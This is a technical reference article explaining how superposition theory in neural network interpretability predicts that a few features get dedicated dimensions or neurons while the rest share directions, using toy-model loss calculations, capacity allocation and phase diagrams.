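# Why superposition theory predicts some dedicated units alongside shared features

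## Dedicated dimensions, dedicated neurons and shared directions

Superposition occurs when an artificial neural network represents more features than it has dimensions, using directions that overlap. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French or an image containing a curve. Researchers use superposition to explain why so many individual neurons in large models respond to unrelated things. In the small networks built to demonstrate superposition, a few features often have a dimension to themselves, while the rest share the remaining dimensions.

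### Features as directions

A network processes its input in layers, and its state at each layer is a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the layer's dimension. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, each word or word fragment has a vector that runs through the whole network, called the residual stream. Each layer takes the residual stream as input and adds its output to it. Many layers are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An MLP multiplies the residual stream by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector, the bias. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to each entry, multiplies the result by a second matrix, and adds the output to the residual stream. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, define a neuron as one entry of the vector between the two matrices. Most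 small-scale work on superposition uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU), an activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Superposition theory assumes that features correspond to directions. If feature i has the value xᵢ on some input and the direction Wᵢ, then the layer's vector is the sum of all the xᵢWᵢ. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a foundational paper largely from the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues argue that this is the natural format for networks built mostly of linear maps, because a neuron in the next layer can pick out such a feature in a single step. They are less sure what a feature is. Their preferred working definition is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular, and it is an awkward starting point for explaining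 dedicated neurons because it already refers to them. Their experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter specifies the features in advance.

A space of m dimensions has room for at most m mutually perpendicular directions. With more features than that, some directions have to overlap, and reading one feature then picks up part of another. The simplest way to read feature i is to take the dot product of its direction with the layer's vector h:

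Wᵢ·h = |Wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ

The term with xᵢ is the signal. The sum is interference, the error from other active features with overlapping directions. No arrangement removes all the overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a lower bound for n directions of length 1 in m dimensions. The squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs of different features, total at least n(n − m)/m. Any five directions in a plane therefore have a total squared overlap of at least 7.5.

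Networks can tolerate this interference for two reasons, and the explanatory post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* finds some form of both in every model of superposition its author knows. First, high-dimensional spaces contain a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, so each overlap can be small. Second, features interfere only when they are active on the same input, and few rare features are active at once. Interference can also help when features are correlated, so treating it purely as error suits independent features better. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a network to compress lists of words that occur together in text. The network gave "December" and "Christmas" overlapping directions, so the presence of one word helped to reconstruct the other.

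### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues work with a very small network. Its input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. A matrix W compresses the list to m numbers, with m smaller than n, and the transpose of the same matrix expands it again:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction Wᵢ, and b is a bias. Training adjusts W and b so that the output x′ reproduces the input x. In the basic version each feature is independently zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a value uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is a weighted squared error:

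L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The ReLU acts on the output only. Nothing nonlinear happens to the hidden vector h itself.

The density of a feature is the fraction of inputs on which it is active, which in this model is 1 − S. A feature that is active on 5 inputs in 100 has density 0.05, and two independent features of that density are active together on only 1 input in 400. The importance of a feature is its weight Iᵢ in the loss. If the network's output for a feature is off by 0.1, the squared error is 0.01, which adds 0.01 to the loss at importance 1 but only 0.001 at importance 0.1. The toy model lets an experimenter vary density and importance separately. Other work uses the term "importance" more loosely. Dravid and colleagues use it to mean a feature's whole value for reducing the loss, which depends partly on how often the feature is active.

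Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a variable's distance from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. It equals 3 for a Gaussian. If a variable is +1 or −1 with equal odds on a fraction p of inputs (its density) and 0 on the rest, its kurtosis is 1/p, which is 1 at a density of 1 and 20 at a density of 0.05. For active values spread uniformly around zero, *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) gives a kurtosis of 9/(5p), which exceeds the Gaussian value when the density is below 0.6. Sparsity thus raises kurtosis, but a feature that is active on every input can also have high kurtosis if its value is small on most inputs and very large on a few.

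Two features that share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions form an antipodal pair, and they interfere when both are active. With W = [1, −1] and b = 0, h = x₁ − x₂, and the network outputs ReLU(x₁ − x₂) for the first feature and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) for the second. If x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which are correct. If x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.5, the outputs are 0.3 and 0, which are both wrong.

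With five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found three different arrangements as they varied the sparsity. When the features were dense, the trained network gave the two most important ones a perpendicular direction each and dropped the other three. At a sparsity of 80 percent the four most important features formed two antipodal pairs. At 90 percent all five were present, as the corners of a pentagon. (The phase diagrams in the same paper map where such changes happen.)

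### Capacity

"Dedicated" and "shared" are the two ends of a scale, and Scherlis and colleagues put a number on it. The capacity of feature i is

Cᵢ = |Wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, i included. The numerator is the squared overlap of the feature with itself, and the denominator is its squared overlap with everything. Elhage and colleagues call the same quantity feature dimensionality and write it in a slightly different form.

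For directions of length 1, the numerator is 1, so capacity depends only on the overlaps. A feature orthogonal to all others has capacity 1/(1 + 0) = 1. In an antipodal pair, the overlap is −1, so each feature has capacity 1/(1 + (−1)²) = 1/2. In a regular pentagon, each direction has two others at 72 degrees and two at 144 degrees. The overlaps are 0.309 and −0.809, and their squares are about 0.095 and 0.655. Each square occurs twice, so the total is 1.5 and each feature has capacity 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5. A feature that the network does not represent has capacity 0 by convention.

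| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single orthogonal feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |

In every row the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the sum can never be higher, though some arrangements make it lower. For example, two directions at 45 degrees, alone in a plane, have capacity 2/3 each, which leaves 2/3 of a dimension unused. Because the sum cannot exceed m, a feature that takes a whole dimension leaves m − 1 for all the rest.

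Capacity measures geometry, not accuracy. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, it equals the squared correlation between a feature and its linear readout before any ReLU. Applying the ReLU can make recovery much more accurate. Shi and colleagues analyze an antipodal pair whose features are either on or off. At a density of 0.05, their formula predicts that the ReLU recovers about 95 percent of each feature's variance, compared with 50 percent for the best linear readout, although the capacity is 1/2 in both cases. Capacity also doesn't show whether later layers use the feature.

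### Orthogonality and alignment

The formula for capacity contains only dot products, which do not change when all the directions rotate together. A capacity of 1 therefore does not determine where a feature's direction lies relative to the neurons.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features along W₁ = (1, 0) and W₂ = (0, 1), so each neuron carries one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Their dot product is still zero and each feature still has capacity 1. But the first neuron now holds 0.71x₁ − 0.71x₂ and the second holds 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂, so each responds to both features. The rotation loses no information, since rotating back restores the original values.

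A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the neuron must be strongly active for two distinct concepts and intervening on those activations must change the model's behaviour with respect to both. Under both definitions, polysemanticity is a property of neurons, while superposition concerns the directions of features. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* treats polysemanticity as the observation and superposition as one hypothesis about its cause. Polysemanticity is widespread. The post describes an attempt to have GPT-4 explain about 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2, in which a short explanation captured more than half of a neuron's variance in only 5,203 cases, under 2 percent. This result is consistent with superposition, but orthogonal features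 that are not aligned with the neurons would also produce it, and accidents of training can too. Shi and colleagues describe models with more than enough width for every feature in which random initialization still puts several features on one neuron, and regularization or noise can keep them there.

A feature's direction may or may not be orthogonal to the directions of all other features, and it may or may not lie along a neuron. All four combinations are possible.

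| | Lies along a neuron | Lies at an angle to the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal to all other features | Dedicated neuron | Dedicated dimension spread over several neurons, as after the 45-degree rotation |
| Overlaps with other features | For example, an antipodal pair on one neuron's axis | For example, a pentagon in a typical orientation |

A dedicated dimension, in these terms, is any direction with capacity 1, whether or not it lines up with a neuron. A feature has a neuron to itself only if it is orthogonal to the other features and aligned with that neuron. The antipodal pair in the bottom row shows that alignment alone is not enough. Both features lie exactly along one neuron, but one pushes it up and the other pushes it down, so the neuron is polysemantic.

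The basic toy model gives features no reason to align with the coordinate axes of h. Replacing W with OW, where O is any rotation, leaves the output and the loss unchanged, because (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW. So whatever makes a feature orthogonal in this model, whether importance, density or something else, cannot by itself explain why the feature should align with a neuron. Axes form a privileged basis when the architecture or training process treats them differently from other directions. MLP neurons have one because their activation function acts on each coordinate separately. Elhage and colleagues list the residual stream and word embeddings as representations without one, because the following weights can be changed to undo any rotation. They add that a privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons but does not guarantee it.

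### Both kinds of unit in one network

When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, some of the trained networks contained both neurons that represented a single feature and neurons that represented several.

Much larger models show something similar, though the evidence is less direct. Dravid and colleagues compared pairs of independently trained networks (language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion) and picked out the neurons that were each other's closest match. In the Pythia family of language models, the outputs of these matched neurons concentrated on fewer vocabulary items as the models grew, while the other neurons showed almost no such concentration at any size. They measured concentration by each neuron's excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) over the vocabulary. This is a proxy for whether a neuron is dedicated to one feature,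 since a neuron can favour a few words and still carry several features. Dravid and colleagues claim only a relative trend between the matched and unmatched neurons.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) also reports that neurons that carry one feature and neurons that carry many can coexist within one layer. It suggests that the network may keep its most important or most frequent features in dedicated neurons and compress the others. This suggestion combines a claim about capacity with a claim about alignment, and each needs its own argument. Both arguments should help explain why one network, and sometimes a single layer, contains both kinds of neuron.

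## What decides whether two features share one dimension

A network with one free dimension and two features to store can keep one feature and drop the other, or store both in the same dimension. Dropping a feature lowers accuracy whenever that feature is active, and sharing lowers it whenever the two features interfere. The toy model is simple enough that we can calculate both losses, and in its smallest version the comparison reduces to one inequality.

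### Benefit and interference

Without the ReLU, the toy model's output is x′ = WᵀWx + b. Elhage and colleagues adapted earlier work by Saxe and colleagues on linear networks to this case, with Gaussian features, and arrived at a loss of roughly

L ∼ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

"Toy Models of Superposition" calls the first sum the feature benefit. A feature with no direction adds its whole importance Iᵢ to the loss, and a feature with a direction of length 1 adds nothing. The second sum is the interference. Each overlap between two features' directions adds to the loss in proportion to the importance of the feature whose output it disturbs.

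Suppose a linear model has two features and one dimension. Dropping the second feature (W = [1, 0]) gives a loss of I₂, while storing both as an antipodal pair (W = [1, −1]) gives a loss of I₁ + I₂, which is always higher. In larger linear models too, representing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the loss.

In a linear model, sparsity doesn't change the trade-off between the benefit of storing a feature and the interference it causes. A single active feature is enough to disturb the outputs of all the features that overlap with it. If every feature becomes ten times rarer, both the interference and the occasions on which a stored feature is useful occur a tenth as often.

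### Counting the active features

To see what the ReLU changes, Elhage and colleagues split the loss by the number of features active on an input:

L = Sⁿ L₀ + (1 − S)Sⁿ⁻¹ L₁ + … + (1 − S)ⁿ Lₙ

Here S is the sparsity and Lₖ collects the losses on inputs with exactly k active features. As S approaches 1, the terms with L₀ and L₁ dominate. L₀ only penalizes positive biases, because a positive bias produces an output on an empty input. L₁ looks much like the linear loss. For an active feature with value 1 it is

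L₁ = Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(|Wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)²

The interference now passes through a ReLU. Suppose only feature i is active and its direction has a negative overlap with that of feature j. If the bias is zero or below, the ReLU for feature j receives a negative number and outputs zero, which is correct because feature j is inactive. Negative interference therefore causes no error on inputs with one active feature.

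Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon overlap by 0.309, so a feature with value 1 causes positive interference, a false reading of 0.309 for each of its two neighbours. A negative bias can cancel a small false reading like this, but it also lowers the outputs of active features.

The overlap in an antipodal pair is −1, the most negative that two directions of length 1 can have, but it still adds no loss when only one feature is active. All of the pair's loss comes from inputs on which both features are active, which are only a fraction p² of all inputs if the features are independent and have density p.

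Shi and colleagues show the limits of this filtering with three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a dot product of −1/2. If only one feature is active, the ReLU recovers it exactly, whatever its value. If all three are active with equal values, their vectors sum to zero. An empty input also gives zero, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

The argument from L₀ and L₁ needs some care when there are many features. With 400 features at a density of 0.05, about 20 are active at a time, and inputs with one or none hardly ever occur. But Elhage and colleagues found that the directions often fall into small groups with no overlap between groups, so the relevant count is the number of active features within each group.

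Other nonlinearities can have the same effect as the ReLU. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, analyzed a version of the model with no bias, equally important features, values symmetric around zero, and an odd power such as t³ in place of the ReLU. They measured how much the best weights reduce the loss compared with an output that is always zero. For d dimensions and density p, the reduction is of order pd if the model is linear or its directions do not overlap. With overlapping directions and the power t³, it is of order pd³ when p is below about 1/d³. When features are sparse enough, sharing therefore gives the benefit of representing on the order of d³ features instead of d. Cubing shrinks small overlaps of either sign (0.1 becomes 0.001), whereas the ReLU removes only negative ones. These results leave out constant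 factors, so they don't determine exactly where sharing becomes beneficial.

### Two features in one dimension

An exact threshold is easy to find for the ReLU model with two features and one dimension. The following calculation, which is original to this reference, leaves out the biases, gives the features separate densities p₁ and p₂, and compares the same three choices of weights that Elhage and colleagues compare in their analytical version.

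An active feature's value is uniform between 0 and 1, so its average square is 1/3. With W = [1, 0], the output for feature 1 is exact and the output for feature 2 is always zero, so the error is x₂. Dropping feature 2 therefore gives an expected loss of I₂p₂/3. By the same reasoning, dropping feature 1 gives an expected loss of I₁p₁/3.

With W = [1, −1], errors occur only when both features are active, and both outputs are then too low by the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller of two independent uniform values is 1/6, and both features are active on a fraction p₁p₂ of inputs. Sharing therefore gives an expected loss of p₁p₂(I₁ + I₂)/6.

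| Weights | Cost with a linear output | Cost with a ReLU output |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 0], drop feature 2 | I₂p₂/3 | I₂p₂/3 |
| [0, 1], drop feature 1 | I₁p₁/3 | I₁p₁/3 |
| [1, −1], share | (I₁p₂ + I₂p₁)/3 | p₁p₂(I₁ + I₂)/6 |

Every loss in the linear column contains the density of only one feature. With the ReLU, the loss from sharing a dimension contains the product of the two features' densities, which is much smaller when the features are rare.

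Feature 1 keeps the dimension to itself when sharing costs more than dropping feature 2. The factor p₂ cancels, and this leaves

p₁(I₁ + I₂) > 2I₂

Dropping feature 1 would give a higher loss than dropping feature 2, because the inequality implies I₁p₁ > I₂(2 − p₁), and the right-hand side is at least I₂p₂. By symmetry, feature 2 takes the dimension when p₂(I₁ + I₂) > 2I₁. If neither inequality holds, sharing gives the lowest loss of the three options.

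Setting I₂ = 1 gives the importance that feature 1 needs in order to keep its dimension:

| Density of feature 1 | Importance needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 199 |
| 0.05 | 39 |
| 0.1 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 |

A feature active on 1 percent of inputs has to be 199 times as important as the other feature to get its own dimension, while one active on 90 percent has to be only slightly more important. If the two features are equally important, sharing is better at every density below 1.

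The density in the table is that of feature 1, which already holds the dimension. Sharing the dimension with feature 2 and dropping feature 2 both add loss only on inputs where feature 2 is active. On those inputs, dropping it adds I₂/3 on average, and sharing adds (I₁ + I₂)/6 multiplied by the probability that feature 1 is also active. Making feature 2 rarer reduces both losses in the same proportion, so its density doesn't affect which is smaller. Even a very rare feature is therefore a bad match for one that is nearly always active.

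The newcomer's density cancels out only if the loss has no penalty on the weights. The blog post *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* adds weight decay, a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights, to the same two-feature model. The penalty is twice as large for [1, −1] as for [1, 0], and the region in which the features share a dimension shrinks as λ grows. In the calculation above, sharing would add an extra λ to the loss. Representing a newcomer with importance 1 and density 0.01 reduces the loss by only 0.0033, so a λ of 0.004 is enough to exclude it even if the two features are never active together.

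The threshold also depends on the distribution of the values. Shi and colleagues consider two equally important features that are either on or off, each with density p. Dropping one gives a loss of p and sharing gives a loss of 2p², so sharing is better only when the density is below 1/2. Two on/off features cancel completely when both are on, whereas two uniform values usually leave a remainder. If the on/off features differ in importance, feature 1 gets its own dimension when p₁(I₁ + I₂) > I₂. At a density of 0.01, it must therefore be more than 99 times as important as the other feature, compared with 199 times for uniform values.

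### The phase diagrams

Elhage and colleagues mapped the same trade-off by training networks. They gave the first of two features an importance of 1 and varied the importance of the second, "extra" feature from 0.1 to 10. They also varied the density, which was the same for both features, from 1 down to 0.01. At each point they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the others. The resulting phase diagram, a map of which outcome occurs under which conditions, has three regions. In one the extra feature is missing, in another it shares the dimension, and in the third it has the dimension to itself.

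An analytical diagram, made by picking the best of the three weight choices at every point, has the same regions. Elhage and colleagues describe the boundaries as first-order phase changes. At each boundary, the loss curves of two arrangements cross, so the best arrangement switches abruptly and the slope of the lowest loss jumps. In the formulas above, at a density of 0.5, the lowest loss rises by 1/6 per unit of the extra feature's importance while the model drops that feature. Once the importance passes 1/3, sharing becomes the better choice and the slope falls to 1/24.

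When both features have the same density p, the formulas predict that they share a dimension if their relative importance is between p/(2 − p) and (2 − p)/p. At a density of 0.9, this range is 0.82 to 1.22. At 0.5, it is 1/3 to 3. Below about 0.18, it covers the full range from 0.1 to 10.

The second pair of diagrams has three features in two dimensions, again with one extra feature of varying importance. In the analytical version, the model can drop the extra feature, drop one of the other two, pair the extra feature with one of the others, or pair the other two and give the extra feature its own dimension. If the other two features have importance 1, the extra one has importance r, and all three have density p, the two-feature losses apply directly. When r is above 1, the last option has the lowest loss, p²/3. When r is below 1, pairing the extra feature with one of the others has a lower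 loss, p²(1 + r)/6, and dropping the extra feature is better still once r is below p/(2 − p).

This greatly changes the threshold for a dedicated dimension. At a density of 0.01, the extra feature needs an importance of 199 in the first setting, but anything above 1 is enough in the second. With two features and one dimension, a feature can have the dimension to itself only if the network drops the other feature completely. With a third feature, the other two can share a dimension, and nothing is lost except on inputs where both are active. The high numbers in the table above therefore apply when the network has to drop the only other feature, not to a rare feature in a large network, where there are many other ways to arrange the rest.

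The analytical diagram leaves out a fifth option, putting all three features in a triangle. Elhage and colleagues expect an equilateral triangle to be optimal when the three features are equally important and equally sparse, but this depends on the values the features take. For uniform values and low density, the calculation used here gives the triangle a loss of about 3p²/8, slightly more than the p²/3 for one pair and one dedicated dimension. If the features are on or off, the triangle's loss is about 1.5p², compared with 2p² for the other arrangement. So an unequal split can be slightly better even when the three features are identical.

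Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, repeated the trained diagrams for both settings and for three features in one dimension. They kept the best of ten models at each point and found clear phase changes in all three cases. They then replaced the single network with a mixture of experts, in which a learned router sends each input to one of several small networks. The sharp boundaries gave way to more continuous transitions, and the experts generally had less overlap between features than the single network. Two features interfere only if the same expert handles both, so the router can separate them in a way that the two-feature calculation doesn't include. The abrupt switch between sharing and not sharing therefore seems to be specific to the single network.

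### Merged features and biases

Comparing a few fixed choices of weights can miss better ones. In a comment published alongside the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact expected loss for all weights in the bias-free model with two features and one dimension. He found a fourth regime, which he called the "confused feature" regime. When sparsity is low and both features are important, the best weights are close to W = [0.71, 0.71]. The two features then point in the same direction, and the network stores only their sum. Elhage and colleagues replied that they hadn't realized this solution was possible without correlated features.

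For two features of importance 1 in the bias-free model, merging has an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4, and antipodal sharing has an expected loss of p²/3. Merging therefore has the lower loss when the density p is above 4/7, or about 0.57. Letting the antipodal weights grow a little beyond 1 moves this threshold to about 0.58. The claim that equally important features share at every density below 1 therefore holds only among the three original choices, which don't include merging.

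McGrath also found that the transition between merged and antipodal weights is abrupt, but that elsewhere the best weights can change smoothly with sparsity. He attributed the blurry area in the trained diagram, around the point where its three regions meet, to this smooth change. Some combinations of sparsity and importance also produce two separate minima, and the better one can be much harder to reach in training.

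Much of the appeal of merging comes from the missing bias. A network with a bias can drop feature 2 and still output its average value, which lowers the cost of dropping it from I₂p₂/3 to I₂(p₂/3 − p₂²/4). With two equal features this is exactly the cost of merging. If the shared code stays as it was, the condition for feature 1 to keep its dimension becomes

p₁(I₁ + I₂) > I₂(2 − 3p₂/2)

With a bias, the required importance also depends on the density of the added feature, but only slightly when features are rare. For p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.05, including the bias lowers the importance required of feature 1 from 199 to 191.5. For dense features the change is large, so the bias-free numbers are poor approximations.

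The activation function also matters. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, reported in another comment that his team had replicated the phase diagrams and that they look quite different with other activation functions. This is expected, because the losses above depend on the ReLU removing negative numbers completely.

### Making one of five features rarer

The trade-off also applies when more than two features share dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained models to represent five equally important features in two dimensions. When all five features had a density of 0.05, their directions formed a regular pentagon. The researchers then changed the density of only one feature.

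As that feature became denser, the other four directions moved away from it, and as it became rarer, they moved closer. The change was gradual until the feature was about 2.5 times as sparse as the rest, at a density of roughly 0.02. At that point the pentagon collapsed, the other four features formed two antipodal pairs at right angles, and the rare feature was no longer represented.

Here too the collapse happens where two loss curves cross. Training often got stuck in the worse of the two arrangements, which let Elhage and colleagues trace both curves. It is also why they fitted each model several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss. Near the crossing point, a single training run can end up in either arrangement.

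In this experiment the new feature's density decided the outcome, although it cancels in the two-feature calculation. An antipodal pair produces errors only when both features are active, so every error requires the new feature to be present. In a pentagon, each feature overlaps positively with its two neighbours, so it produces a false reading for them even when it is active alone. A rare feature's neighbours therefore disturb its output at the same rate however rarely it occurs. The benefit of storing the feature falls in proportion to its density, and below some density the errors outweigh that benefit.

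Positive overlaps add so much loss that the pentagon depends on its biases. With no biases and directions of length 1, false readings on inputs with one active feature would add about 0.32p to the loss in total, nearly as much as the p/3 added by dropping one of the five features. The trained models reduced this loss with a slightly negative bias, which cuts off small false readings, and used longer directions to make up for the signal the bias removes.

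*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) considers many equally important features and distinguishes solutions that represent all of them from solutions that overlap some and drop others.

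## How a fixed number of dimensions is divided among many features

With many features, there are too many possible arrangements to compare one at a time. Scherlis and colleagues instead ask how much capacity each feature should get. For N features in D dimensions (the n and m of the toy model), the problem is to minimize the loss L subject to

0 ≤ Cᵢ ≤ 1 for every feature, and C₁ + C₂ + … + C_N = D

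Here L is the lowest loss the network can reach with any weights that give the features those capacities. The argument assumes that giving a feature more capacity never raises the loss. Whether this holds depends on the model. The argument also assumes that some set of weights exists for every allocation that meets the constraints, which Scherlis and colleagues prove.

### All, nothing or equal marginal value

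The marginal value of capacity for feature i is −∂L/∂Cᵢ, the rate at which the loss falls as the feature gets more capacity. Suppose two features each hold part of a dimension and one has a higher marginal value. Moving a little capacity to it from the other then lowers the loss, so the allocation wasn't optimal. At the optimum there must be one threshold μ that satisfies three conditions:

| Capacity of feature i | Condition |
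|---|---|
| Cᵢ = 0 | −∂L/∂Cᵢ ≤ μ |
| 0 < Cᵢ < 1 | −∂L/∂Cᵢ = μ |
| Cᵢ = 1 | −∂L/∂Cᵢ ≥ μ |

The threshold is the minimum marginal value at which a feature receives more capacity. A feature that already has a whole dimension may be well above the threshold, but it has no use for a second dimension. A feature with no capacity is below the threshold even for its first small share. Features can hold a fraction of a dimension only if their marginal values exactly equal the threshold, which is why so many features end up with a capacity of 0 or 1.

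If marginal values were fixed, they would rarely equal μ exactly. With diminishing returns, a feature's marginal value falls as its capacity grows, so several features of different importance can each receive capacity until their marginal values fall to μ. A feature gets a whole dimension only if its marginal value is still at least μ when its capacity reaches 1.

With increasing returns, sharing is unstable. If two similar features hold half a dimension each and the first takes a little capacity from the second, giving the first still more lowers the loss by more than taking it from the second raises it. The loss therefore keeps falling as capacity shifts, until the first feature has the whole dimension and the second has none.

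### The quadratic model

To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues analyze a small network that performs a computation, whereas the ReLU toy model only compresses and recovers its input. The target is a single number,

y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ²

and the network has D neurons. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the inputs, and the output is the sum of these squares plus a bias. The features are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and kurtosis k. Scherlis and colleagues call vᵢ the importance of feature i, but it is a coefficient in the target and not a weight on the loss.

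Suppose there are two features with v = 1 and only one neuron. If the neuron computes (x₁ + x₂)², it outputs x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂. The first two terms are correct and the third is interference. The average square of the interference is 4 at any density, because the features are independent and have variance 1. If the network instead drops the second feature and uses the bias to supply the average of x₂², the expected loss is the variance of x₂², which is k − 1. A rare feature must take large values to have variance 1, so in this model sparsity increases the loss from dropping a feature but doesn't change the interference.

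The network can also shrink both weights to reduce interference. With the best weights, sharing has a loss of 4(k − 1)/(k + 1), which is lower than k − 1 exactly when k is greater than 3.

For any number of features, the expected loss is

L = (k − 1) Σᵢ (nᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ nᵢ²(1/Cᵢ − 1)

where nᵢ = |Wᵢ|² is the squared length of feature i's direction. The first sum is the error in each feature's own contribution. The second is the interference, and it follows from the definition of capacity: the squared overlaps of feature i with all features, itself included, add up to nᵢ²/Cᵢ, and subtracting the overlap with itself leaves nᵢ²(1/Cᵢ − 1). Interference is a matter between pairs of features, yet here each feature's own length and capacity are enough to calculate it.

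For a given capacity, the best squared length is

nᵢ = (k − 1)vᵢ / (k − 3 + 2/Cᵢ)

and the marginal value of capacity is then

−∂L/∂Cᵢ = 2(nᵢ/Cᵢ)² = 2[(k − 1)vᵢ / ((k − 3)Cᵢ + 2)]²

Capacity appears only in the denominator, where it is multiplied by k − 3. Returns to capacity therefore diminish when the kurtosis k is above 3 and increase when it is below 3. When k is exactly 3, the marginal value is 2vᵢ² at every capacity.

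It is convenient to write the threshold μ as 2λ² (this λ has nothing to do with weight decay). Setting the marginal value equal to μ gives the allocation for k > 3:

Cᵢ = [(k − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2] / (k − 3)

with results below 0 replaced by 0 and results above 1 replaced by 1. A feature gets a whole dimension if vᵢ ≥ λ, and the network drops it if vᵢ ≤ 2λ/(k − 1). The value of λ is whatever makes the capacities add up to D. When the kurtosis is 3 or less, the D features with the largest vᵢ get a dimension each and the rest get nothing. The one exception is a tie at a kurtosis of exactly 3, where any split between the tied features is equally good.

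The geometry changes smoothly with the capacities. The features that share dimensions form one group, in which squared length is proportional to capacity, nᵢ = λCᵢ. As vᵢ rises, feature i's vector gets longer and more nearly orthogonal to the others. When its capacity reaches 1, the feature leaves the group, and from then on its length can change without affecting any other feature.

Scherlis and colleagues also trained versions of this model with ReLU and with GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, in both the target and the network. The general pattern was the same, with capacity switching abruptly between 0 and 1 for dense features and changing gradually through fractional values for sparse ones. The exact threshold of 3 is specific to the quadratic version.

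### Six features in three dimensions

Suppose five features have v = 1, the sixth has v = V, and there are three dimensions. If V is also 1 and the kurtosis is above 3, each feature gets half a dimension. As V rises, the sixth feature takes capacity from the others. Once it has a whole dimension, the other five share the remaining two and hold 2/5 each. Their allocation formula then fixes λ, and the sixth feature keeps its dimension as long as

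V ≥ 5(k − 1)/(2k + 4)

At a kurtosis of 10, this is 45/24 = 1.875. A value of V = 1.5 is below that and gives the sixth feature a capacity of about 0.80. The network drops the sixth feature when V falls to 10/(3k + 1).

| Kurtosis | Sixth feature dropped at or below V = | Whole dimension from V = |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1.875 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 2.16 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 2.43 |
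| No limit | 0 | 2.5 |

Sparsity lets the network keep features of almost any importance, but the importance a feature needs to get a whole dimension never rises above 2.5. In general, this ceiling is (N − 1)/(D − 1) for N features in D dimensions, so it is higher when more features share the same number of dimensions. With 400 features in 30 dimensions, it is about 13.8.

For two features in one dimension, the requirement is V ≥ (k − 1)/2, which grows without limit as the kurtosis k increases. The ReLU threshold for two features also grows without limit as the features become rarer.

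### Features with different densities

The published solution gives every feature the same kurtosis, so it can't show whether a dense feature among sparse ones is more likely to get its own dimension. The following extension is original to this reference. Let feature i have kurtosis kᵢ, with mean 0 and variance 1 as before. Because the features are independent, repeating the derivation changes only the first sum in the loss:

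L = Σᵢ (kᵢ − 1)(nᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ nᵢ²(1/Cᵢ − 1)

The marginal value has the same form as before, with kᵢ in place of k. At Cᵢ = 1 the denominator is kᵢ − 1, which cancels the same factor in the numerator and leaves 2vᵢ². Every feature with a kurtosis above 3 therefore still needs vᵢ ≥ λ to get a whole dimension, and making the feature denser does not lower this threshold.

Below a kurtosis of 3, a feature has increasing returns, and what matters is whether a whole dimension is worth its price. A whole dimension saves (kᵢ − 1)vᵢ², the loss from dropping the feature. If many other features share the remaining space, so that λ hardly moves, giving up a dimension costs them about 2λ². The feature then gets a dimension when

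vᵢ ≥ λ√(2/(kᵢ − 1))

This requirement rises as the kurtosis falls. Low kurtosis therefore prevents a feature from sharing a dimension without making it easier to get a dedicated one. If a feature's vᵢ is too low for a dedicated dimension, it gets nothing when it is dense but could keep a fraction of a dimension when it is sparse.

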